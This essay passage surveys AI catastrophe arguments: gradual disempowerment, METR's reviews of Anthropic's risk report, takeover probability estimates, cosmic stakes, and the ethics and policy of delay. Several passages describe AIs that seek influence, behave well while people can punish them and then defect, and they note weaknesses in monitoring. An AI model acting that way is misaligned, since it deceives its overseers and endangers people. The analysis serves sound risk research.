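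The remaining objection is that AI will help defenders as much as attackers. Chan and colleagues think this may be true of computer security, where both sides work at the speed of software. In biology, AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccine. Holding back a model can also give defenders a head start, but only if the leading company is willing to wait and its rivals are far enough behind. Amodei says that holding back the Mythos models allowed many companies to secure their systems before such capabilities became widely available, but lost Anthropic much of its lead.

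### Losing control gradually

Humans could permanently lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways this could happen over years or decades, neither of which depends on one AI suddenly becoming more capable than the rest.

In the first, people get what they can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to raise a company's stated profits than its real value. As AI takes over more decisions, society becomes extremely good at improving such figures while what they were meant to measure gets worse. People notice something is wrong, but they understand the system less and less, and they rely on AI to carry out every reform.

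In the second, training happens to produce some AIs that seek influence, because doing so helps them score well on many tasks. They behave well while people can punish them. Then a shock such as a war or natural disaster disrupts the economy, and so many systems fail or defect at once that people can't recover. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it happens across a whole society that has come to depend on AI.

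*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control even if no AI seeks influence. Kulveit and his co-authors start from the fact that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. If AI can replace people in each of these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue rather than their citizens' work often take less notice of what those citizens want.

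Losses in one area can then make losses in another harder to resist. People who no longer earn much have less political influence, so they are less able to get laws passed to protect their income. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that kept people in charge of decisions AI makes better and faster would lose business to one that didn't.

One reply is that people would still own the AI and could vote, so they could instruct it to look after them. Aligned AI might even make citizens more effective, by giving everyone the equivalent of a good lawyer and a good accountant. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that formal rights would survive indefinitely once the people who held them had nothing that companies or governments needed. There are few historical tests of this, because no society has ever been able to do without human labour. In the reply's favour, a gradual process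 leaves years in which to act, which a fast take-off might not. Even a take-off that is slow by Christiano's measure might leave only a few years.

### How great the danger is now

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The rating rests partly on Anthropic's view that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and partly on its view that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found.

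On 20 October, METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

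If an AI is safe only because its capabilities are limited, an intelligence explosion would end that safety by removing the limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is evidence about how soon that might happen. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

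Christiano opened his lectures in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and the president of the United States could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He said the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped it was much lower in practice, because he didn't expect them to go that fast, but he still considered it exceptionally high with realistic policies.

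In September, Christiano put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). If he still held that view in November, "high" meant about one in seven within three years. His estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration in AI research did change, rising from a half to about two thirds in two months, though he described the data behind it as low-confidence. He said that no quantitative model supports any of these figures.

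Patel also reports an estimate from their interview that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This estimate covers only whether AI could succeed. A takeover would also require an AI motivated to attempt one, and METR's reviewers did not think the available evidence could confidently rule out such a motive even in July's models.

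## How much of the universe an AI catastrophe could affect

Christiano defines an AI takeover by who decides what happens on Earth. According to the fifth step of the combined argument, the effects could also reach billions of other galaxies. Physics limits them to the affectable universe, the region that something leaving Earth today could still reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances.

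### Why the reachable region is finite

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds neighbouring galaxies together, but the distances between separate groups are growing. In the standard model of cosmology, these distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

Suppose cosmic distances already doubled every 12 billion years, as they eventually will. In its first 12 billion years, a beam of light would cross a stretch of space that measures 8.7 billion light years today. During the next 12 billion years, everything ahead of it would be twice as far apart, so it would cover only half as much distance as measured today, then a quarter as much, and so on. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. The real limit is a little lower because space is currently expanding faster, in proportion to its size, than it eventually will.

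The affectable universe has less than 5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The observable universe contains everything whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Much of that light set out when space was far more compact, so we can see many galaxies that nothing from Earth can ever reach. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

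About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, and the reachable region loses only one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. Waiting a million years before setting out would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will remain within reach.

All of these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe, keeps a constant density. The measurements Ord cites fit that assumption to within about 10 per cent. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the number of reachable galaxies might have no limit. If it grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart even atoms, and there would be much less time to travel.

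### Sending machines to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation in our solar system could send probes to every galaxy the probes could reach. Their plan is consistent with known physics but needs machines that nobody has built.

Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams, including the AI that runs it. Small replicators exist in nature. An acorn can weigh one gram and grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, and no one has made a machine of any size that can copy itself from bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a replicator in a detailed 1980 design.

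The energy would come from the sun. Machines on Mercury would mine the planet, turn the rock into solar collectors and put these into orbit to beam back power for more mining. If the machines started with one square kilometre of solar panels and took five years to turn each batch of rock into working collectors, they would take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. The sun's output and Mercury's gravity are well measured, but nobody has tested fully automated mining and manufacturing on this scale.

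Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for slowing down. Such launches are physically possible, though no existing gun comes anywhere near the necessary speeds. The table gives the three versions of the plan. The last column shows how long the launches would use all the power the collectors could supply.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Bright galaxies within reach | Launch time |
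|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

Slowing down is one of the weakest parts of the plan. A rocket has to slow its unused fuel as well as its payload, so the mass it needs grows exponentially with speed. Stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes a 31-tonne fission rocket, and stopping it from 99 per cent of the speed of light would take one heavier than Jupiter. These figures assume an almost perfect engine. By the same equation, a fission rocket with an engine half as efficient would need a mass of about 9,600 tonnes instead of 31. A probe might save fuel by braking against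 the magnetic field of its destination galaxy, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave this out of their calculations.

Dust is the other weak point. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 unshielded probes would have to set out for one to survive the longest journey, and they allow for 40. This number also grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so if there were ten times as much dangerous dust, their formula would require about 700 trillion probes for each of the farthest galaxies. Forty probes per galaxy would then be enough only within about a tenth of the distance, a region containing roughly a thousandth as many galaxies.

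The probes would also have to work after travelling for millions or billions of years. Ord suggests that they could repair themselves or travel in large numbers, but no one can test a machine for that long.

A superintelligence could spend millions of years solving these problems and lose access to very few galaxies in the meantime, so it would be rash to assume that it must fail. Its top speed is harder to guess, and it matters a great deal because the reachable volume depends on the cube of the speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe. A probe that coasts also loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands, which can halve the distance it covers.

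### Why the spread would be slow

Even if an AI spread at nearly the speed of light, the volume it could occupy would grow at most with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, doubling that volume would take another 260 years, and after a million years it would take another 260,000. Each doubling in an intelligence explosion can come sooner than the last, but each doubling of the occupied volume has to take longer, however intelligent the AI is. A year after setting out, its fastest probe would be less than a quarter of the way to the nearest star. Over billions of years, cosmic expansion would make the growth slower than cubic. Light needs about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in the affectable universe and 60 billion to reach 90% of them.

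The intelligence explosion and the spread through space are therefore separate processes. An AI might finish most of its self-improvement within a few years and then spend billions of years travelling. The spread also doesn't depend on a fast take-off. If AI took a century longer to surpass humans, only about 300 of the 20 billion galaxies would pass out of reach.

### How AI differs from an asteroid

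An asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would leave the other planets and galaxies as they were, and any civilisations elsewhere would never notice. Complex life could survive on Earth for perhaps another billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve.

A misaligned superintelligence could outlive its makers. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would have a use for every planet and star it could reach, and a reason to stop anyone else from using them first. It would also be better suited than flesh-and-blood humans to long journeys through space, which Ord thinks they would find particularly hard to survive. Humans could send out an obedient AI in the same way, so a dictator's rule might also spread far beyond the Earth.

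The asteroid and the AI are equally bad for humanity's own prospects, because in both cases our descendants get none of the 20 billion galaxies. But the asteroid leaves the galaxies free for other beings, while the AI might take them. The result of the AI taking them could be worse than an empty universe if it created minds that suffered, or better if it created minds that lived well.

### From stars to possible lives

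In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars and that each could support 10 billion people, which makes 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than 10^13 possible lives.

He also considered people who exist as computer simulations. He assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 people, and the supercluster 10^38.

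The same method works for the whole affectable universe. Take 10^22 stars, the middle of Ord's range, with 10 billion biological people around each. Over a billion years, or 10^7 centuries, the number of lives would be:

10^22 stars × 10^10 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^39 lives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates about 10^35 human lives. This is ten thousand times lower than the previous estimate because he counts at most about 10^20 stars, assumes that only a tenth of them have a planet people could live on, and puts one billion people on each. His figure for simulated people is about 10^58, and the difference comes mostly from the assumption that a computer program can be a person.

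These totals are what the available matter could support if everything went well. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, accounts for the chance that things go badly and still estimates about 10^30 lives in expectation, or 10^28 on extremely pessimistic assumptions about space settlement. Whether lives that may never exist should count morally is a separate question.

### If AI could not or would not expand

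If probes could reach other stars but not other galaxies, an AI would be limited to the roughly 250 billion stars of the Milky Way, about 40 billion times fewer than in the calculation above. If probes couldn't reach even the nearest stars, it would be limited to the solar system. Neither limit would make a takeover less likely or help anyone alive when it happened.

An AI might also not aim to expand, for example if its only goal were to complete its current task or keep its own reward signal high. But launching probes would take very little of an advanced AI's resources, so even a weak reason might be enough. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation with no use for the galaxies might still occupy them to keep rivals out, and the same could be true of an AI. Bostrom (2008) adds in *Where Are They?* that a single expansionist civilisation could fill the galaxy even if all the others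 stayed at home. Similarly, one AI on Earth with far-reaching goals would be enough to start an expansion, unless other AIs or people stopped it.

### If other civilisations are expanding too

Other civilisations may already occupy part of the affectable universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and stop only where they meet one another.

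If evolution has to get through about six very improbable steps, the chance that a planet has produced intelligent life rises with the sixth power of time. Most intelligent life should then appear much later than we did, around small stars that burn for trillions of years. In the grabby civilisations model, we arrived early because civilisations like ours have a deadline. Grabby civilisations will soon have filled the universe, and no new civilisation like ours can start inside their territory.

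Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding alien civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. They estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If so, an AI from Earth would get at most about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that physics would allow it to reach. The rest would go to other civilisations whatever happened on Earth. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, neighbouring civilisations would probably take our share too, but after an AI catastrophe a misaligned AI would already hold it.

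The exact numbers deserve little confidence because they rest on one planet's history, the date humans appeared, and the absence of visible aliens. Hanson and colleagues also call the model plausibly over-simplified. But an estimate of the stakes that counts all 20 billion galaxies assumes that no one else will claim them, and nobody knows whether that is true.

### The silent sky

If AI regularly destroyed its makers and then expanded, we might expect to see signs of it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched from about 2.6 million galaxies two billion years ago, travelling at half the speed of light, could have reached us by now. If one civilisation in each galaxy had reached our level by then, and one in a hundred of these had produced an expanding AI, about 26,000 AIs would have had time to get here. Astronomers have found no sign of any.

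Bostrom uses Hanson's term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that we could see. The filter may lie in our past, if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilisations at our stage nearly always fail. Lewis (2015) argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that an AI that expands through space is a poor candidate for a future filter, because we would see it or it would already have wiped us out. So the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect this kind of AI to be the main danger.

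That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. It counts against the combination of two claims, that civilisations like ours are common and that they often produce expanding AI. Someone convinced of the second claim can conclude that civilisations are very rare. If ours is the only one among millions of surrounding galaxies, the silence is compatible with any probability of catastrophe on Earth. The argument counts equally against friendly AI that expands.

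One reply is that fast expansion is hard to detect before it arrives. If an AI started a billion light years away and expanded at 99 per cent of light speed, its probes would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from its launch (ignoring cosmic expansion). At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to notice it. In the online discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, another posting of Lewis's argument, a commenter objected that speed cannot explain why the sky looks empty if civilisations are common. The commenter argued that expanding AIs would have occupied most of the available planets long ago, so most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do.

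The machines might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silent sky is evidence against civilisations that visibly use the energy of whole galaxies, but that it does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. This weakens the argument from the silent sky. However, quiet machines that had reached our galaxy would have left the Earth alone for a very long time, and a paperclip maximiser would not do that.

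The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI is the filter that cuts civilisations short, according to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024). To explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, such an AI would have to destroy its makers and then fail to spread, perhaps because it could not survive without them. If Garrett is right, AI is extremely dangerous to humanity, but the catastrophe would stay near Earth and, like an asteroid impact, leave other galaxies undisturbed.

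## Whether stakes of that size should decide what we do

If the reachable galaxies could support 10^39 lives, even a small chance of losing them looks like a strong reason to act. This sixth step of the combined argument comes largely from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with the effects of delay. Every second of waiting to settle the Virgo Supercluster prevents trillions of possible lives, so it might seem that people should develop technology as fast as they can.

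Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses a small part of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Suppose the resources last a billion years and yield the same value each year. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 per cent of the total. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains about as much, so it would be worth waiting 10 million years to do so. Cosmic expansion would take about 50 million years to carry 1 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, which gives a similar figure.

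The delays people argue about last years or decades. On the same assumptions, waiting a century would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just one in 10 million.

This comparison assumes that nothing else goes wrong while we wait. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers together posed an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, ten years of waiting would add about one percentage point. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risk from AI against such background risks, and finds that accepting a few per cent of AI risk could be a rational gamble for humanity. The number of galaxies doesn't affect that calculation, because either kind of catastrophe would lose the same future.

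In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom showed that the argument also works without space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be about 10^16 more lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. As a rule of thumb, he proposed maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

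### The ethical premises

The argument counts people who may never exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. With today's population, the second war would kill about 80 million more people than the first. Parfit thought it would be many times worse. If possible people count, one reason is that it would also prevent everyone who would have lived later. Another reason to agree with him, mentioned in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, is that extinction would end art, science and every culture. That loss does not grow with the number of galaxies.

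The argument also depends on value adding up without limit, so that a trillion good lives are a trillion times as valuable as one. Bostrom notes that this only has to be true of some important part of what is valuable. But someone who thinks value levels off, so that a second galaxy of happy people adds little to the first, could think extinction terrible without caring much whether humanity ever leaves the solar system.

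Finally, the argument gives future lives the same weight as present ones. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, 10^39 lives lived 10,000 years from now would count for less than one life today. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting, but it would not hold at that rate. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting, because a person's date of birth seems no better a reason to ignore their suffering than their place of birth. It is more reasonable to discount for the chance that the future never arrives, and doing so matters a great deal.

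All of this assumes that most future lives would be good. If expansion mainly produced suffering, the same arithmetic would count against it.

### If only actual people count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist, so preventing a possible person's birth harms nobody. Extinction would still be a disaster, because it would cut short the lives of everyone alive. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would take about 40 years from each of six billion people, a loss he thought comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

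Such a view can also favour speed, since advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die of old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence either kills everyone at once or develops medicine that keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability of catastrophe, launching immediately is better than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

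The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching now with never launching, when we could also launch later. In Bostrom's later models, safety improves with time, and everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year until the launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, waiting another year raises life expectancy only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. Lowering the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies about six months of delay, compared with 10 million years if we also count possible people.

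Six months is probably too short. At 170,000 deaths a day, a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year. The model assumes 2.5 per cent, spreading deaths evenly over time even though most people alive today are decades from death. At the actual rate, one percentage point would be worth nearly two years.

In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is between zero and several years. It is longer if people are averse to risk and, in many cases, if they care less about the distant future. He often favours developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to test. But an intelligence explosion could make that the hardest moment to stop, especially if rivals are a few months behind.

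The averages also hide a conflict between old and sick people, who gain most from speed, and young and healthy people, who lose less by waiting. One critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics.

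### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

In a 2007 post called *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky named a problem for anyone who multiplies probabilities by enormous stakes. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a story, also titled *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

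Pascal has clearly gone wrong, but it is hard to say where. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years instead, with a 99.9 per cent chance that the new ticket works. Then he offers a hundred years for another 0.1 per cent cut in the probability, and so on. Each trade looks sensible. After 50,000 of them, she has a ticket for an unimaginably long life and less than one chance in 10^21 of getting it.

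Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three unattractive implications. If a theory is reckless, it implies that the whole series of trades is acceptable. If it is timid, it implies that we should refuse some trade that offers a vastly larger prize for a minute increase in risk. If it is neither, it implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

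Philosophers call the reckless option fanaticism, and some defend it. An upper limit on value would avoid it, but then the value of saving people now could depend on how close the universe already is to that limit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that avoiding fanaticism makes present choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including some in ancient Egypt.

We don't need any of this to take a risk of several per cent seriously. Carlsmith and Christiano both estimate the danger from AI at above 10 per cent, and people routinely insure against much less likely events.

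One person's work may still have only a tiny effect. If 10,000 people together cut the risk by one percentage point, each cuts it by one in a million on average. As with voting or paying towards a flood barrier, each share is small because many people contribute, not because the group is unlikely to succeed.

A more serious problem comes from the size of the stakes. Suppose someone gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 simulated lives a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. The expected number of lives is still 10^49, which is 10 billion times the estimate of 10^39 biological people. A hypothesis this person considers almost certainly false would then determine nearly the whole result. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses similar reasoning in a story about a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint and supports the request with plausible facts about the long-term future. The charge of fanaticism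 is therefore a strong objection to letting the largest imaginable future settle every decision, though it is a weak objection to concern about AI.

### Why high risk can make safety less valuable

It seems obvious that preventing extinction matters more when extinction is more likely. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that this can be false, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Let *v* be the value of each century humanity survives, and *h* the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is:

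*v*(1 − *h*) + *v*(1 − *h*)² + *v*(1 − *h*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

If *h* is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries. If *h* is 1 per cent, it is worth 99.

Now remove this century's risk and leave all the later risks unchanged. Every term loses one factor of (1 − *h*), so the sum becomes *v* ÷ *h*. The gain is:

*v* ÷ *h* − *v*(1 − *h*) ÷ *h* = *v*

Removing this century's risk gains one century of value whatever the size of the risk, because a higher risk now also means a shorter future later. With a 20 per cent risk, surviving this century secures a future worth five centuries, counting this one, so removing the risk gains a fifth of five centuries, which is one. With a 1 per cent risk, surviving secures a hundred centuries, and removing the risk gains a hundredth of that, which is also one. By the same reasoning, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a whole century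 when the risk is 1 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

One century is still worth a lot. Eight billion people would live 800 billion years between them in that time, so cutting the risk by even a thousandth would be worth 800 million years of life, though that is far less than 10^39 lives.

Spreading into space raises the value of later centuries, but the galaxies matter mainly if humanity is likely to survive long enough to reach them. If each century's value grew with the cube of time, as it might during steady expansion in every direction, and existential risk were 20 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 times the value of the present century. If the risk were 0.2 per cent in every century, the same proportional cut would be worth about 75 million times that value.

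In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) makes a related criticism of published estimates. Bostrom's 2013 calculation assumes a reduction in total existential risk over a billion years. A project that makes this century safer does not achieve that reduction if later centuries stay dangerous.

### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, powerful technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will become very low if people survive for long enough. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

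| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever happens this century. Still, someone who gives the best case in the table just a 10 per cent chance should value the cut in risk at 16 centuries or more.

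Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. People may become wiser, but probably not enough to make the future hundreds of times safer. As they get richer, they may spend more on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave that spending to others. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but a colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

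He leaves out the reason that matters most here, which is that superintelligence itself might end the danger. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. The same technology would then create the greatest risk and, if it went well, remove most of the others. This is coherent, because an AI able to take over the world might also be able to protect it.

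But even if we survived the arrival of superintelligence, the risk would still have to stay extremely low for thousands of centuries, through every later generation of AI and every dispute over who controls it. A single world authority might keep the risk that low, but it might also be the kind of permanent tyranny that counts as an existential catastrophe.

If only superintelligence can end the dangerous period, a permanent ban on it would leave humanity in danger forever. The argument would then support delaying superintelligence until it is safe, but not giving it up.

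### How long our influence lasts

Even if civilisation lasts for millions of years, what people do now may stop mattering long before it ends. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this by including events that cancel the difference an action made. If a project saves humanity from extinction, a later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place, either by evolving on Earth or by arriving from elsewhere.

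Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. For work on existential risk, he makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by only one percentage point. The $1 million would pay for two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

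If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit is 0.00012 years of healthy life per year. This benefit would take about 80 million years to match that of the public health programmes, so cancelling events would have to be rarer than that. If people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of lives at stake keeps growing, so one cancelling event every 7,400 years on average would be rare enough.

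The assumption about what money can achieve matters at least as much as the assumption about space travel. Tarsney also mentions an estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. At that price, the same $1 million does 5 million times as much good, and on Earth alone the benefit would match that of public health spending after about 17 years.

The harm from a misaligned AI that occupied the surrounding galaxies would be harder to undo than the harm from most catastrophes, because the AI could stop any other species from replacing humanity. But the effects of securing a good outcome might still be temporary. If an event that erased those effects happened once every 100,000 years on average, nearly all the expected benefit would come within the first million years or so. Settlers moving at a tenth of light speed would travel only 100,000 light years in that time,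 so other galaxies would add little to the expected benefit.

Tarsney thinks that concern for the far future survives his challenge if people simply maximise expected value, because even a small chance of a very stable civilisation adds so much of it. But he warns that the advantage of working on the far future over public health could then depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^−18 or less, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. On more optimistic assumptions, the probabilities could be above 10^−8.

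### The people alive today

Many people who work on AI risk make a much simpler argument: AI could kill everyone now living. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the probability of that by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Tarsney's figures for public health imply a cost of about $3,000 per life saved. At that rate, the reduction would be worth $240 billion, without counting any future people. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity, the same reduction would be worth $120 billion.

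The danger may also be close enough to matter to people in middle age. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's 2026 paper partly for this reason. He is 58 and writes that the race towards superintelligence affects his chances of reaching 65. Thorstad, too, accepts that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some work on existential risk.

An argument for caution that considers only people now alive also has to count what AI could do for them. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, people would die of those diseases during a delay, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes AI. Someone who argues this way can defend a pause of several years that makes AI much safer, but would find it hard to defend a pause of several centuries.

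### Which conclusions need the galaxies

If the risk of an AI catastrophe is several per cent and people can reduce it at a reasonable cost, the lives of the 8 billion people alive today justify a large effort to prevent it, even without counting the future lives that other galaxies could support. Those future lives are also irrelevant to choosing between two ways of reducing the same risk at the same cost, since the better one is whichever reduces it more.

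Other conclusions require only that humanity has a long future on Earth. Extinction could be far worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, because Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth is more than a million times the present population. For the same reason, a delay of centuries to improve safety could be worthwhile, if possible people count and other risks stay low in the meantime.

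The cosmic premise matters most for stronger claims. One is that reducing existential risk should come before almost every other good cause, even when the chance of making a difference is as small as 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity stayed on Earth, that claim would hold only if the benefit lasted tens of millions of years. Another is that a misaligned AI would be worse than an asteroid because it could take galaxies from other civilisations.

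## What the arguments are used to justify

People who agree that an intelligence explosion could end in a permanent loss of human control still disagree about what to do. Some want to ban more powerful AI, and others want to slow its development. Some want governments to watch AI research much more closely, so that they can act when they need to. The companies building the technology have mostly argued that careful developers should stay ahead. The right response depends on the danger, but also on whether a ban would hold, whether researchers would use extra time well, and whether a company in a race can stay careful.

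### Stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should try to build a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control one and a failed attempt would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they propose that an international authority monitor any collection of computing power that could train stronger AI, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods, since such methods would soon make a limit on chips ineffective. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient every year, five years from now eight chips could do what takes almost 2,000 today.

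The case for a ban also assumes that governments could enforce it without causing unacceptable harm until the control problem is solved. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might mean bombing a data centre in a country that refused to comply. If extinction is otherwise nearly certain, even a serious risk of war may be worth taking. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe at just over 10 per cent, and at that level the case for risking war is much harder to make.

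Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban also covered AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

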